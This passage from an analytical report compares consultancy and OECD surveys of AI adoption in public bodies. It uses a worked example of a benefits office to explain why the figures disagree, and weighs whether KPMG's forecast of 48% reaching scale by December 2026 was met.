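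Roland Berger's *Industry deep dive* (2026), published in July, is the rival survey most favourable to KPMG's forecast, and also comes from a consultancy. Among public-sector respondents in the Gulf states, 32% called their AI fully scaled, 54% said they were scaling it, and 12% said their initiatives had stalled. National strategies and government mandates push Gulf organisations to adopt AI, so they are likely to be ahead of many others. The same mandates may also make officials reluctant to admit they are behind.

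EY, another consultancy, describes governments as less advanced in AI than KPMG does. Its *How data analytics and AI in government can drive greater public value* concludes that deployment remains low even though governments understand what AI could do. The full study, *How can the transformative power of data and AI drive greater public value*, surveyed nearly 500 senior government executives in 14 countries, and 64% agreed that AI will lead to significant cost savings and staff redeployment. Like KPMG's finding that 84% expected a more strategic role for AI, this figure measures expectations.

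Many businesses have the same problem. The OECD cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in 14 countries in which many commercial and government respondents had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full production.

### Why the figures disagree

Most of these sources could be right at the same time, because they count different things. Suppose the benefits office has 20 AI use cases. Eleven are in development, four are in pilots and five are in production, including the letter-sorting tool. Only that tool has a measured return, receives regular funding and handles a large share of the cases it was built for. Of the 3,000 clerks, 2,250 have tried a chatbot at work.

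| Method | Result for the same office |
|---|---|
| Count countries that use AI, as the OECD does | Its country counts as a user |
| Count use cases in operation, as in the American inventory | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| Ask employees whether they use AI | 2,250 of 3,000, or 75% |
| Ask the technology chief to choose a stage, as KPMG does | The top stage, if she believes several tools pay for themselves |
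| Apply the four-part test | 1 system of 20, or 5% |

Everyone in this example has been honest and accurate. A newspaper could report that 75% of the office uses AI, that three-quarters of its AI projects are unfinished, or that it has reached scale, and cite a figure for each claim.

Even surveys that count organisations can get different results because of their wording and the mix of organisations they cover. Roland Berger's respondents called their AI "fully scaled", while KPMG's had to choose an answer that also mentioned returns across several use cases.

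An organisation can also put more projects into production without increasing its share of successful ones. If the benefits office starts another 20 projects next year and puts five more into production, it will have ten in operation instead of five, but the share will still be 25%.

The American 29% is less discouraging than it looks, because an agency needs only a few successful systems to reach KPMG's top stage, however many experiments it is also running. An agency with 200 projects, 20 of them at scale, would easily qualify despite a success rate of 10%.

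### The 48% in December 2026

If the returns must be measured, governments almost certainly missed the forecast. Few OECD countries had measured the effects of even one government AI use case by the end of 2024, and evaluations like the British ones take many months. Nearly half of large public bodies are very unlikely to have gone from little or no measurement to proven returns on several systems by the end of 2026.

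The answer is less certain if organisations can judge their own returns, as they did in KPMG's survey. The Gulf survey's 32% is 16 points below KPMG's forecast of 48%. To close that gap, about 30% of the respondents who were still scaling would have to finish by the end of the year. That is possible in the Gulf, where 91% of respondents expected to spend more on AI. It would be harder for public bodies in general, which probably started from a lower level.

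The Gulf result is close to the upper end of the earlier estimate that a quarter to a third of large public bodies reached the top stage. The Gulf is likely to be ahead of other regions, so the figure elsewhere may well be lower. The survey only modestly supports the estimate, because it covered one region and used a looser question.

KPMG could check the forecasts most directly by asking the same 115 people which stage their organisations have reached. Comparing each person's answer with their own forecast would show who was too optimistic, which a new sample could not do. KPMG could also ask respondents at the top stage to name two systems and say what share of staff or cases each one reaches, how the organisation measured the return and which budget will pay for it in 2027.
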